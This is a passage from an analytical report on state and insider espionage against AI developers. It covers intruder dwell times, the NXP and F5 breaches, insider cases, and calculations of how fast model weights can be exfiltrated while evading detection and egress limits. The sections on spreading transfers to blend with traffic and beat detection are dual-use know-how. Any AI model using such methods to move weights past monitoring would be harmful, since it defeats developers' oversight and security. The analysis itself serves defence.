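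Ransomware lowers the median for all cases. Google Cloud reports that in 2024 the median was five days when the attackers themselves told the victim, ten when the victim found the break-in and 26 when an outsider reported it. Attackers announced 14% of all break-ins in 2025 and 44% of those that involved ransomware, so at most about a third of break-ins involved ransomware. If all of those had ended within 14 days, only about a quarter of the other cases would have ended that quickly. The true effect is probably smaller, but it is one reason the 14-day median for all cases is a poor guide to espionage. The 122-day median covers only espionage, so ransomware does not affect it.

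All of these statistics except Nortel's come from the clients and investigations of one firm, and it is hard to tell whether this makes intruders' stays look longer or shorter than they typically are. A company that hires outside investigators has probably had a serious break-in, which may have lasted longer than most. But a company that can afford them may also have a better security team than most and find intruders sooner. The sample may suit AI developers better than it first appears, because Kutscher reports that high-tech companies were the largest group, with 17% of the investigations.

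A state intruder that wants lasting access to an AI developer might stay undetected for four months to a year, as a reasonable working range. The 122-day median is at the low end because missing cases and lost entry dates both make it an underestimate for such intruders. A developer that monitors its appliances and keeps its logs longer could find intruders sooner than the companies in these samples did.

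### How many models a stay would span

An intruder who entered Anthropic's networks on 9 June 2026 and stayed for 122 days would have been there until 9 October. In that time Anthropic released five models: Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. If Anthropic had found the intruder after 14 days, the intruder would have been there only for the release of Fable 5.

Not all five releases would have been worth stealing. Sonnet models are smaller and cheaper than Opus models, so a rival that had just copied Opus 5.5 would have gained little from Sonnet 5.5. But an intruder evicted on 9 October might also have stolen an unreleased model.

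The simple model of the lag gives a rough idea of what stays of different lengths are worth. It uses the assumptions of the main example, including a seven-month lag without theft and a new copy every three months. The intruder takes its first copy on the day it enters.

| Stay | Type of figure | Copies taken | Rival's average lag over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all cases, 2025) | Median | 1 | 5.5 months |
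| 122 days (espionage, 2025) | Median | 2 | 4.8 months |
| 356 days (APT1) | Average | 4 | 3.5 months |
| 393 days (BRICKSTORM) | Average | 5 | 2.9 months |

A stay of 122 days helps the rival only a little more than a single theft, because it allows just one more copy of the model. The rival's average lag falls to half of the original seven months only if the stay lasts nearly a year. An intruder that timed its copies to follow major releases could do better than one that copied at fixed intervals.

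These numbers are only opportunities to copy the weights, since an intruder on the network does not necessarily have access to them. Dwell time starts when the intruder enters its first machine, which may be a firewall or an office laptop, while the developer may keep its weights on separate machines that few employees can reach. If the intruder needs two months to get to those machines, a 122-day stay leaves two months for copying. At the three-month interval, that is enough for one copy, the same as a one-off theft. A 393-day stay would still leave time for four copies.

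Past intrusions also provide little evidence of how long an intruder could stay undetected while repeatedly copying files as large as a leading model's weights. APT1 and the BRICKSTORM group mostly took documents, code and email, and each large transfer would give the developer another chance to detect the intruder.

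## What intruders took from two technology firms over time

A long stay reduces a rival's lag only if the intruder keeps taking new material, which average dwell times do not show. Break-ins at the Dutch chipmaker NXP and the American network-equipment company F5 provide better evidence. Like an AI developer, both companies depend on designs or code that they keep improving, though neither builds leading AI models.

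### NXP: visits every few weeks

NXP makes chips for smartphones, smartcards and electric cars. A hacking group called Chimera had access to its network from late 2017 until early 2020, according to the Dutch newspaper *NRC*. Slashdot's *Hackers Spent 2+ Years Looting Secrets of Chipmaker NXP Before Being Detected* reproduces an account of the newspaper's findings, with some passages in translation. *NRC* relied on several unnamed sources and on a report by the security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the group. Fox-IT mentioned only a European semiconductor company, which *NRC* identified as NXP.

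Shilov reports in *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company* that the hackers started with login details from earlier leaks at sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook, then guessed passwords. NXP's accounts also required a second proof of identity, which the hackers got around by changing the phone numbers on the accounts.

Fox-IT based its description of the group's next steps on several victims, so the details at NXP may have differed. The hackers searched an employee's mailbox and cloud storage for instructions on connecting to the company's internal network. SC Media's *Hackers hijacked cloud accounts of high-tech and aviation firms* describes one victim where they found such a document and entered the company's portal within an hour. Once they controlled a first computer, they obtained a list of administrators and tried likely passwords until one worked,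 according to Duo's *Attackers Eyeing Cloud Platforms*. An administrator's account let them move from server to server, looking for manuals, stored email and shared folders of designs.

At NXP the group searched employees' mailboxes and network drives for chip designs. It packed what it wanted into encrypted archives and uploaded them to cloud storage services such as Microsoft OneDrive. Judging by Fox-IT's logs, the group came back every few weeks to look for interesting new data and more accounts to break into.

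Fox-IT dated the first break-in to early in the fourth quarter of 2017, about 27 months before NXP found out. If "every few weeks" means every three or four weeks, the group made 30 to 40 visits. Christo Butcher, who led Fox-IT's threat intelligence work, told SC Media that intruders in this industry look for designs of upcoming products and for research that may underlie later generations of technology. Fox-IT and its parent company, NCC Group, warned other possible victims that the group might still be in their networks "looking for your most recent crown jewels", according to Security Magazine.

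This fits the pattern of a continuing supply of data, but it is harder to say how much each visit added. Van Gerven, in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*, reports that "large amounts" of sensitive data left the network but that nobody has made clear which designs and software the data included. The hackers may have taken most of the valuable material in the first few months and found little on later visits.

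An intruder who checked an AI developer's systems this often would rarely find a new model more than a month late. Under the same assumptions as before, the simple model of the lag shows that copying every month instead of every three months lowers the rival's average lag from 1.75 months to 1.25. The difference is small because most of the remaining lag is the month it takes to put a copy into service. Frequent visits would help more with timing, because the intruder could copy a new model soon after the developer finished it and skip the months when there was nothing new.

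NXP learned of the group through the investigation of a breach at another company, not through its own monitoring. In September 2019 hackers got into the reservation systems of Transavia, a Dutch airline. Fox-IT investigated and noticed connections with internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters, according to Computable. The group had apparently used one victim's network to reach another. Without that link, the group might have stayed in NXP's network longer, as it did at another victim, where it stayed for three years, according to Fox-IT.

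NXP learned of the break-in in January 2020, and Fox-IT helped it remove the intruders. Butcher said that Fox-IT had removed the group from its clients' networks in April 2020. If those clients include NXP, the group may have kept some access for about three months after NXP discovered the break-in. NXP then improved its monitoring and tightened its rules on which employees could see data and move it within the company.

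The group's identity matters because a state can give stolen designs to its own companies, whereas a criminal has to find a buyer. CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, had already blamed Chimera for a year-long campaign against Taiwan's chip industry. Its *Threat Attribution* compared that campaign with Fox-IT's findings and concluded with high confidence that the same China-based group was responsible. The two campaigns shared 42 of 67 techniques, although CyCraft acknowledges that Chinese groups often share tools and methods. According to Innovation Origins, seven Taiwanese chip companies were also among the victims. Spying on so many companies in one industry looks more like a long-term collection programme than a search for one design.

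### F5: a long stay and a long silence

F5's main product, BIG-IP, directs traffic in large organisations' networks and controls who can use their applications. Claims Journal (2025), reprinting a Bloomberg report, says F5's customers include 85% of the Fortune 500. Someone who understood BIG-IP's weaknesses could try to break into thousands of other networks.

F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that a state-backed intruder was in its systems, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American financial regulator. The intruder had "long-term, persistent access" to the environment where F5 develops BIG-IP and to the platform where its engineers keep technical knowledge. At an AI developer, the equivalents would be the systems that hold the training code and the research team's internal documents.

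F5 did not say publicly how long the intruders had been in its network (The Hacker News, 2025). It told customers that the intruders had been there for at least 12 months, according to unnamed people quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China* (2025). Other people F5 had briefed said the intrusion began in late 2023, about 20 months or more before its discovery. They also blamed hackers working for the Chinese state. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

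Claims Journal's account of what happened inside F5's network comes from these people. The hackers entered through F5 software that staff had left exposed to the internet, against the advice F5 gives customers. They moved to the company's virtual machines and then did almost nothing for more than a year. Intruders typically use this tactic to wait until the victim's logs of the break-in have been deleted, and some companies keep logs for only about a year. The hackers used BRICKSTORM, the backdoor found in the long break-ins at law firms and technology companies.

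At some point the intruders downloaded parts of BIG-IP's source code, the human-readable instructions from which F5 builds the product. They also took information about undisclosed security flaws that F5 was still working on. Other stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. Most of the customer data that F5 had identified by late October was internal notes about its dealings with customers, according to F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025).

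F5 found no evidence that the intruders had altered its source code or the systems that turn the code into finished software. Two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, reviewed and supported this conclusion. F5 also found no sign that the intruders had reached its financial records, customer-management and support systems, or the source code of NGINX, another of its main products.

The lack of evidence is more reassuring about the source code, which the reviewers could examine directly, than about what the intruders read or copied. F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, wrote that the company's statement about exploited flaws was based on the "available logs". If the intruders did wait for older logs to expire, F5 may never learn everything they took.

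The intruders had lasting access to F5's networks, but the company's filing does not give the dates or number of downloads, so it is unclear whether they took files once or repeatedly. If they entered in late 2023 and stayed inactive for more than a year, they had at most about ten months to collect files, which would have allowed for either.

Such a period of inactivity would, at some stages, work against a rival that wanted an AI developer's newest models. In the main example, the benefit of a stolen copy runs out after a year. An intruder that copied one model and then lay low for a year would by then have gained no more than a one-off thief. It would do better to lie low before copying anything, although it would miss the models released in the meantime.

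Of everything F5 lost, the information about unfixed flaws most resembles a stolen model, because its value fades. F5 disclosed the break-in on 15 October 2025, 67 days after learning of it. The US Department of Justice had decided in September that a delay was justified. Techzine's *Hackers were two years inside F5* reports that F5 released fixes for 44 flaws after the incident. A stolen description of one of these flaws became useless against any customer who installed the fix. To keep a stock of unfixed flaws, the intruders would have needed to keep their access or find new flaws in the stolen code.

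F5 hired the security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant and reported no new unauthorised activity after it began to contain the intruders. It improved its monitoring and its system for finding and updating vulnerable machines. It also installed CrowdStrike's detection software on the BIG-IP equipment at the edge of its own network. Burger admitted that the company's controls had been "uneven". An AI developer could make the same mistake by guarding its weights closely while leaving the equipment around them exposed.

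### Turning stolen files into an advantage

The hackers kept coming back to NXP's networks for more than two years, which suggests that lasting access was useful to them, though they may have returned only because they hoped to find something useful or had orders to collect whatever they could. NXP confirmed that they had stolen intellectual property but said the theft had caused no material damage. According to SC Media, the company had not told the public because it thought there was little risk of anyone using the data to reproduce its designs.

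NXP had reasons to play down the loss, since a company that makes security chips for payment cards and phones does not want customers to think that a foreign state has the designs. F5's experience suggests that disclosure can be expensive. Its shares fell by more than 10% on 16 October, the day after the announcement. It later cut its forecast of revenue growth for the 2026 financial year to between 0% and 4%, according to Levi & Korsinsky's *Cybersecurity Breach Practices at Center of F5, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026). The law firm blames the breach for lost sales, but it was looking for shareholders to join a lawsuit, so it had an interest in making the damage sound large.

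Another reason for caution is that NXP was still investigating how much data the hackers had taken, and what kind, when it assessed the harm. The company disclosed this in its annual report for 2019, in the same passage where it wrote that it did not believe the break-in had materially harmed its business.

"Material damage" is also the wrong measure of a rival's gain. A Chinese chip company could have saved years of work by using NXP's designs without taking enough sales to matter to NXP's shareholders. The thief might instead have studied the designs for weaknesses in the payment cards and phones that use the chips, or read NXP's plans to decide which products to develop.

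Still, NXP's claim about reproducing its chips is plausible. A manufacturer needs the right production equipment, and a design that suits one factory may need a lot of work before another can make it. Engineers have to understand why the designers made their choices before they can adapt the design. East Germany's spying likewise helped most in industries that were already close to the West German standard.

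Source code is easier to use for what F5's intruders probably wanted to do. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Mandiant says the hackers behind BRICKSTORM steal technology companies' code to look for flaws, which they use to break into the systems of those companies' customers. The thieves can do this themselves, without a factory or a new product. By late October 2025, F5 had seen no evidence that anyone was exploiting the flaws described in the stolen files.

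A later development casts some doubt on F5's early assessment of the danger. On the day it disclosed the break-in, F5 published an advisory about a BIG-IP flaw that it thought could only disrupt service. In March 2026 it reclassified the flaw as one that lets attackers run their own commands on the equipment, and attackers were already using it, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026), which does not connect these attacks with the stolen files. F5's October fix worked, so customers who installed it quickly may have been safe. But F5 took five months to recognise how serious the flaw was, even though it had no reason to hide the severity once a fix existed.

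A model's weights are even easier to use because they run as they are. A thief with the means to run the model can use it without understanding why any number has the value it does. The thief can also check the weights almost at once by asking the model questions and comparing its answers with those of the developer's public version, whereas a chipmaker has to manufacture a stolen design before testing it in the same way. An AI developer that lost a complete set of weights could not reassure its investors as NXP did, unless it had encrypted the file and kept the key safe.

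Research secrets are more like chip designs. An internal document may record that a new training method worked but omit the settings, the data and the earlier versions that failed. The rival's researchers have to fill in the gaps and test the result. They can often test it with a small training run, which is quicker than manufacturing a chip, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

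Persistent access makes it easier to fill these gaps. A one-time thief has only what was in the files that day, while an intruder who can return can look for the missing settings once the rival's engineers discover they need them. The intruder can also read the researchers' email, as Chimera did at NXP, and see which methods the developer keeps for its next model and which it abandons.

A steady supply of stolen methods is worth less the longer a rival takes to apply them. Suppose the rival's methods, like its models, trail the leader's by seven months. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, the rival needs about 1.8 times as much as the leader to match it. Steady theft lowers that to about 1.7 times if the rival takes six months to apply each method, and to about 1.2 times if it takes two months.

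A rival that needs six months to put each stolen method to use would therefore gain very little from stealing new ones every few weeks. But the calculation treats all methods as average, and a secret that the rival would not otherwise have discovered for years could justify the six months. With most other methods, the rival would gain more from better engineers, or from someone inside the developer who could explain what the documents leave out.

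## Insiders who pass on secrets for months or years

A rival can recruit one of the developer's employees or get one of its own people hired there. Either kind of insider can explain what stolen documents leave out, and can also steal them. An engineer in the American aerospace industry kept up this kind of contact with China for more than two decades.

### How an insider differs from a hacker

An insider already has a working account, a badge and colleagues who answer questions, all of which a hacker may spend months trying to get. The security team has no malware or strange logins to find, because the insider opens the files as part of the job. An engineer also knows which experiments worked, and can pick out a few useful pages where a hacker might have to copy a whole store of documents.

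Insiders can pass on some secrets without copying a file. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that around 1,000 employees of a leading American developer had fairly broad access to its research secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. If a researcher writes down a remembered training method at home, the company's software cannot detect it.

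Insiders usually see only what their jobs require. Someone who prepares training data may never be able to open the weights, while a hacker with an administrator's password can use every system it unlocks. An employee who keeps asking about other teams' projects may attract attention. Insiders also take a greater personal risk, because they live where the police can arrest them, while state hackers usually work from their own country. An insider may also lose their nerve, change teams or resign, which ends the rival's access even if nobody suspected anything.

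Employees can also leak secrets without knowing it. OpenAI's security training includes a story about a stranger who befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint. A friendship like that could last for months. The company also tells staff to wipe whiteboards, in case a rival has recruited the cleaners.

### Cases that went on for years

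Dongfan Chung worked on the Space Shuttle for Rockwell, and for Boeing after it bought Rockwell's space business in 1996. According to American prosecutors, people in China's aviation industry were sending him lists of the information they wanted as early as 1979. He sent them engineering manuals, including 24 on the B-1 bomber, and travelled to China to give lectures. He retired in 2002 but returned the next year as a contractor. When agents searched his house in September 2006, they found more than 250,000 pages of documents.

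Neither of Chung's employers caught him. Investigators came across him while looking into Chi Mak, an engineer at another defence contractor. A judge convicted Chung of economic espionage in 2009 and sentenced him the next year to 15 years and eight months in prison.

The pages in Chung's house are a poor measure of what China received, because he may have sent copies of some and kept others to himself. His field also changed slowly enough that a shuttle manual could stay useful for a decade or more. His contacts could therefore wait years for one, whereas a rival in AI would need an insider who delivered within months.

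A recent case in the chip industry comes closer to that. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former engineer at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, and two engineers who had stayed there after he left for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes equipment for chip factories. Prosecutors said that from late 2023 until the first half of 2025 he repeatedly asked his old colleagues for details of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process, so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines and win orders. TSMC detected the activity through its own monitoring. Tokyo Electron dismissed the former engineer and said it had found no evidence that the information had gone to outsiders.

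According to prosecutors, this arrangement supplied the missing settings. The person asking knew the process and what the machines lacked, and put the questions to people who still had access. A former employee of an AI developer could do the same for a rival by staying in touch with friends on the old team.

The best-documented case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. They put the number of files at more than 1,000 in the 2025 indictment and showed the jury more than 2,000 pages at trial. The files described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a custom networking card. As far as the charges show, they did not include a leading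 model's weights.

According to the original indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He also had an intern use his badge while he was in China so that he would seem to be at the office. Google questioned him in December 2023 about some later uploads, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any company material. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a start-up. It then searched its records and found the older uploads, the first of which was about 19 months old.

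A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. The usual range was zero to six months, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

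Ding spent nearly a year copying files, but it is unclear whether any rival had a year of access. Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024) reports that when prosecutors first charged him, they did not allege that he had given specific stolen data to either of the two Chinese companies he was involved with, one of which was his own start-up. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google. If he was saving them for the start-up, the year of copying was preparation for a single theft. How far a rival lags behind depends on when it receives the material, so an insider who hoards files until the end helps it little more than one who takes everything on the last day.

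### Files taken on the way out

Employees who copy files as they change jobs are a familiar problem in Silicon Valley. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that recruits brought confidential files with them, and xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI, according to the *Journal*. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco have accused three former Apple engineers of taking secrets from the company's self-driving car project to jobs with Chinese companies, Bloomberg reports.

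An employee who takes files when leaving commits a one-off theft, and the files start to go out of date immediately. On the trend described earlier, a rival using 16-month-old methods needs four times as much computing power as one using current methods. But departing employees can also explain the files, and they remember which ideas failed, which may save the new employer months of experiments. Much of this help is legal, because an engineer's general skills belong to the engineer.

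Employees who steal files when they leave are probably over-represented in the court cases. A company that loses an engineer to a competitor knows whom to suspect, when to start looking and who may have the files. Someone who copies a little each week and stays in the job gives the company none of these clues, and the leak may come to light only by chance or through another investigation, as happened with Chung.

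### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, American prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* summarises the criminal complaint. On 30 September OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. Investigators believe it had been there since about 28 September. They say security cameras showed the engineer, Alfozan, who had no permission to enter the room, checking behind the television on 5 October. That day guards found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. The FBI arrested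 him on 9 October.

Prosecutors have since described a longer period of recording. At a hearing on 24 November, they said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of which allegedly captured OpenAI meetings, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that prosecutors said the OpenAI recordings came from throughout September, and that he had sorted them by date, used AI to transcribe some and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. If so, the recording had gone on for weeks before anyone found a device. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the *Financial Times*, puts the total at more than 160 hours.

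Prosecutors also say that Alfozan was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government while he was recording. According to their filings, a member of the royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to that government. They have called the allegations "wholly out of character" and described him as an over-curious tinkerer. They have also pointed out that he is charged with breaking a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

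The prosecutors conceded part of this shortly before the November hearing, when they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But at the hearing they said his computer held trade-secret material. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", Tse said. In December prosecutors asked a judge to return him to custody because of his Saudi ties, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

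OpenAI said in October that it had no sign of improper access to its model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. That is reassuring about the most valuable files, but people can discuss research plans aloud without opening those files. At an ordinary speaking pace, 160 hours of continuous talk is about 1.4 million words, or less than ten megabytes of text. Even if most of the meeting recordings are silence or small talk, a rival would learn from them what a company planned to do next, which it could not learn from the weights of a finished model.

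### Workers hired under false identities

Recruiting an employee requires finding someone willing, and anyone approached may report it. North Korea has avoided this by getting its own people hired. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, and accomplices in the United States keep the company laptops in their homes so that the workers appear to log in from there.

In June 2025 American prosecutors described one such scheme, which had placed workers in jobs at more than 100 American companies. One of the overseas workers had accessed restricted military data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Wages seem to be the main aim, but a worker with access to a company's code can also copy it.

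People with false identities already target AI developers, though they are not necessarily North Korean. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors before its November 2026 stock-market listing that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of job applicants using false identities. Constantin's account of the filing does not say whether any of them were hired.

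The North Korean workers in Mandiant's cases typically lasted about four months, which may not be long enough to steal weights. A new contractor has to earn trust before getting access to anything sensitive, and a developer can require people who work with the weights to come to the office. Internal code and documents are easier targets. Dismissing one worker may not end the access, since the same person can apply again under another name or may have recommended a colleague.

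### The chance that at least one employee is compromised

Suppose that each employee with access to important secrets has a probability p of working for a rival, and that these probabilities are independent. The chance that one employee is honest is 1 − p, and the chance that all n of them are honest is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

probability of at least one compromised employee = 1 − (1 − p)^n

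Dean starts with a compromise rate (p) of 0.5%, counting people as compromised if they actively leak sensitive information to the other side, as spies or under coercion. He calls this rate roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He expects the rate to peak at 1% in 2026. The table adds a lower rate for comparison.

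| Share of staff compromised (p) | 1,000 people with access | 200 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 63% | 39% |
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 87% | 63% |

Dean also estimates that 1,000 people had access at the leading American company in 2024, and he expects the company to cut that number to about 200 and then 100 during 2027.

Staff turnover also increases the number of people who have had access. If a company has 200 people with access and replaces 40 of them a year, 320 people will have had access after three years. If each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them was compromised is 80%, though that person may have since left.

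The rate is little more than a guess. It implies five spies among 1,000 people, and adding or removing one or two names changes it a lot. David Greenglass, who passed on bomb drawings from the Los Alamos laboratory, was a machinist and may not belong among the 1,000 most important people. The number of known cases is also a minimum. Historians revealed only in 2019 that Oscar Seborer, a technician at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union.

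Several of the atomic spies were communists who helped a wartime ally out of conviction. China probably has fewer such sympathisers in American AI companies, but it can offer money or a senior job, and can put pressure on employees' relatives in China. The rate could plausibly be several times lower or higher than 0.5%.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because spies often recruit people they know. Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law, Greenglass. According to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*, prosecutors accuse a married couple and a relative, all engineers with ties to Iran, of taking files from Google and another company. One has pleaded not guilty.

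If compromised employees come in groups, the chance of having at least one is lower than the formula suggests. As an extreme example, suppose that 200 people consist of 40 groups of five, and that each group is either entirely honest or entirely compromised. With the same average rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one compromised employee falls from 63% to 18%. But a developer that finds one compromised employee should expect to find four more.

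A rival's choice of targets has a similar effect. Suppose there is an even chance that rivals have recruited 1% of a company's staff or no one at all. The average is again 0.5%, but the probability of at least one spy among 1,000 people is about 50% rather than 99%.

Under most of these assumptions, a large developer that obviously interests several states is still more likely than not to have a compromised employee. The estimate for 100 or 200 people is much less certain. Careful selection should make the remaining staff more trustworthy than average, but a rival would concentrate its efforts on them. Dean assumes, without direct evidence, that these effects roughly cancel out.

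### Suspicion by nationality

Several officials in the Trump administration regard Chinese employees at AI companies as a security weakness and allege that some share secrets with Beijing, according to the *Journal*. The argument has some basis, because a government has more ways to pressure its own citizens than other people, especially if their families still live in the country. Ding and Chung were both born in China, but Chung had become an American citizen, so a rule based on citizenship would not have excluded him.

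Such a rule would also have missed most of the known spies at Los Alamos. Three of the four, Greenglass, Seborer and Theodore Hall, were Americans by birth, and the fourth, Klaus Fuchs, was a German-born British scientist.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40 of the 200 people with access come from the suspected country and that 1% of them are compromised, compared with 0.375% of the others, which keeps the average at 0.5%. Excluding all 40 reduces the chance of at least one compromised employee from 63% to 45%, while excluding 40 people at random would reduce it to 55%. The developer would lose a fifth of its team, nearly all of them honest, to lower the chance by ten percentage points more than random exclusion would. The gain would shrink if the rival responded by recruiting people of other nationalities.

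Suspicion of Chinese researchers could drive away many skilled staff, because China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. The best evidence on how suspicion affects researchers comes from universities, after the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Those who felt threatened may have been more willing to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not go. Employees of AI companies also earn far more than academics and might put up with more suspicion.

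When such people do leave, the rival may gain more from them than it could have from a spy. In 1950 the American government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected he was a communist. It held him under partial house arrest for about five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of ballistic missiles.

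Vetting people individually avoids some of this harm, and *AI Security Priorities* includes vetting designed for sensitive AI work in its agenda, though not among the ten areas ranked most important. But a check at hiring is a poor predictor of what someone will do years later. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before his first upload. Anthropic warns in its filing that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join, and the company says it also monitors for insider risks.

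## Moving model files out without being noticed

An insider or a hacker who has gained access to a model's weights still has to get a very large file out of the developer's data centre. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that the file can leave only through the internet connection or physically, for example on a hard drive. The developer can guard both routes. It is much harder to stop research secrets from leaking, because a page of notes fits in a chat message.

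In Dean's comparison, a thief has to move about 2 terabytes of data in a month to steal weights and 1 kilobyte to steal secrets. A kilobyte is fewer than 200 words, but Dean counts its loss as serious if it comes from the 10 kilobytes of recent research that would help a rival most. He describes the difference as about a millionfold, though his figures differ by a factor of two billion.

### How long a copy takes

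A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1.05 terabytes. The time needed to copy it is its size divided by the transfer speed. The table shows what three speeds would mean for a rival that keeps copying the developer's latest model. It uses the lag model's main example, in which the rival needs a month to put each copy into service.

| Speed | Time per copy | Rival's average lag |
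|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 29 hours | 1.8 months |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 2.1 months |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 122 days | 6 months |

At the two higher speeds, the intruder takes a copy every three months, as before. At the lowest speed, a copy takes four months, so the intruder has to copy continuously. Each model is then five months old when the rival first uses it, and the rival's lag is back to seven months by the time the next one arrives. The copying shortens the rival's average lag by only a month.

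An intruder can take every new model only if each copy takes less time than the developer needs to produce the next one. For models three months apart, that requires about 0.13 megabytes a second. A slower intruder has to skip some models, and at a low enough speed the theft stops helping at all. This happens when the copying time and the month of setting up together equal L0, the lag the rival would have had anyway:

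minimum useful speed = file size / (L0 − set-up time)

If L0 is seven months, the intruder has six months to copy the model and must transfer about 67 kilobytes a second. If L0 is nine months, 50 kilobytes a second is enough. A group that wants to misuse the model and does not care how old it is could accept an even slower transfer.

These speeds are low compared with a data centre's ordinary traffic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a group of 72 AI chips serving a large model to users needs to send roughly 1.4 megabytes of text a second. At that rate, one group would take a little over eight days to send as much data as the example model contains, and 200 groups would take about an hour. A leak at the minimum useful speed would equal about 5% of one group's traffic.

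The hacking group APT1 took 6.5 terabytes from one organisation over ten months, an average of about 0.25 megabytes a second. That is enough data for six copies of the example model. But the theft happened before 2013, and AI developers now design some of their defences specifically to catch large transfers.

### What lasting access changes

A thief who wants one copy and does not mind being discovered afterwards can work fast. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks by how much time they leave the defender. A very fast leak is over before anyone can intervene. One that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to stop it, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model that has lost its value.

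An intruder with lasting access has more time to learn what normal traffic looks like, and can spread a transfer over a long period so that no single day stands out. However, it then has to avoid mistakes throughout. If the developer notices the transfer partway through, the intruder is left with part of a model, which is worth far less than a complete one, and loses everything it would have collected later.

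If the chance of detection on any one day is p, the chance of finishing a transfer that takes n days is (1 − p)^n. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with p at 0.1%, which gives an intruder an 89% chance of completing a 122-day transfer. That overstates the intruder's chances, because the median stay in recent espionage cases was also 122 days, which implies a daily chance of detection of nearly 0.6%. At that rate, the intruder has a 50% chance of completing one 122-day transfer, a 12.5% chance of completing three in a row, and a 93% chance of completing a 12-day transfer.

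The formula makes fast transfers look safer than they are, because it assigns the same risk to every day, no matter how much data the intruder moves. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this. For someone moving a terabyte, the daily risk is probably higher than the 0.6% implied by the espionage cases.

### Egress limits

An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a data centre, works even if the developer has not noticed the intruder. If the cap is 10 gigabytes, nobody can steal more than that over the network by any method, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) observe in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*.

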